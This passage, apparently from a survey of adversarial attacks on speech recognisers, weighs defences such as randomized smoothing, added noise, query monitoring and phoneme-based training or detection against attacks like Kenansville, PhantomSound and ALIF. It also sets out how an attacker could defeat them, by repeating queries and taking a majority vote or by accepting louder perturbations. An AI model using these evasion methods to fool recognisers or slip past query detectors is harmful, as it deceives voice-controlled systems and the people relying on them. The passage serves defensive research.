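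Smoothing could still help without the guarantee. It should reduce a recent recogniser's accuracy only modestly, since white noise at 20 dB barely affected wav2vec 2.0 in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. The larger drawback is computation, because transcribing a hundred copies takes a hundred times the work. Long transcripts also rarely match word for word, so the provider has to combine them by some method other than a simple vote.

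Adding noise to a single copy and letting the answers vary would take less computation. Misleading answers would disrupt Kenansville's binary search, just as the varying answers of an audio-language model would. An attacker who knew this could send each version five times and use the majority answer, but that would take 75 queries, enough to fill the fingerprint detector's memory. Random noise and monitoring might therefore work better together than separately against short searches. The attacker could also ignore the misleading answers and accept a somewhat louder perturbation, and only an experiment could show which strategy would serve the attacker better.

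### Defences that use phonemes

The same limited search found no defence against these attacks that uses phonemes in training or detection. Training could concentrate on vowels, which Abdullah and colleagues consider the most vulnerable sounds. However, consonants ranked highest on Wit, so such training might protect the wrong sounds on some recognisers. A fair trial would be to train two copies of a recogniser with the same total amount of damage, confined to vowels for one copy and spread at random for the other, and then attack both.

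To detect attacks, a provider could match the phonemes of the transcript to the recording and look for speech that matches none of them. If PhantomSound turned "turn right" into "turn left", much of "right" would still be in the audio. A television or a second speaker would also leave unmatched speech, so false alarms could be frequent. The check would also miss ALIF, whose audio contains the phonemes of the phrase that the recogniser returns.
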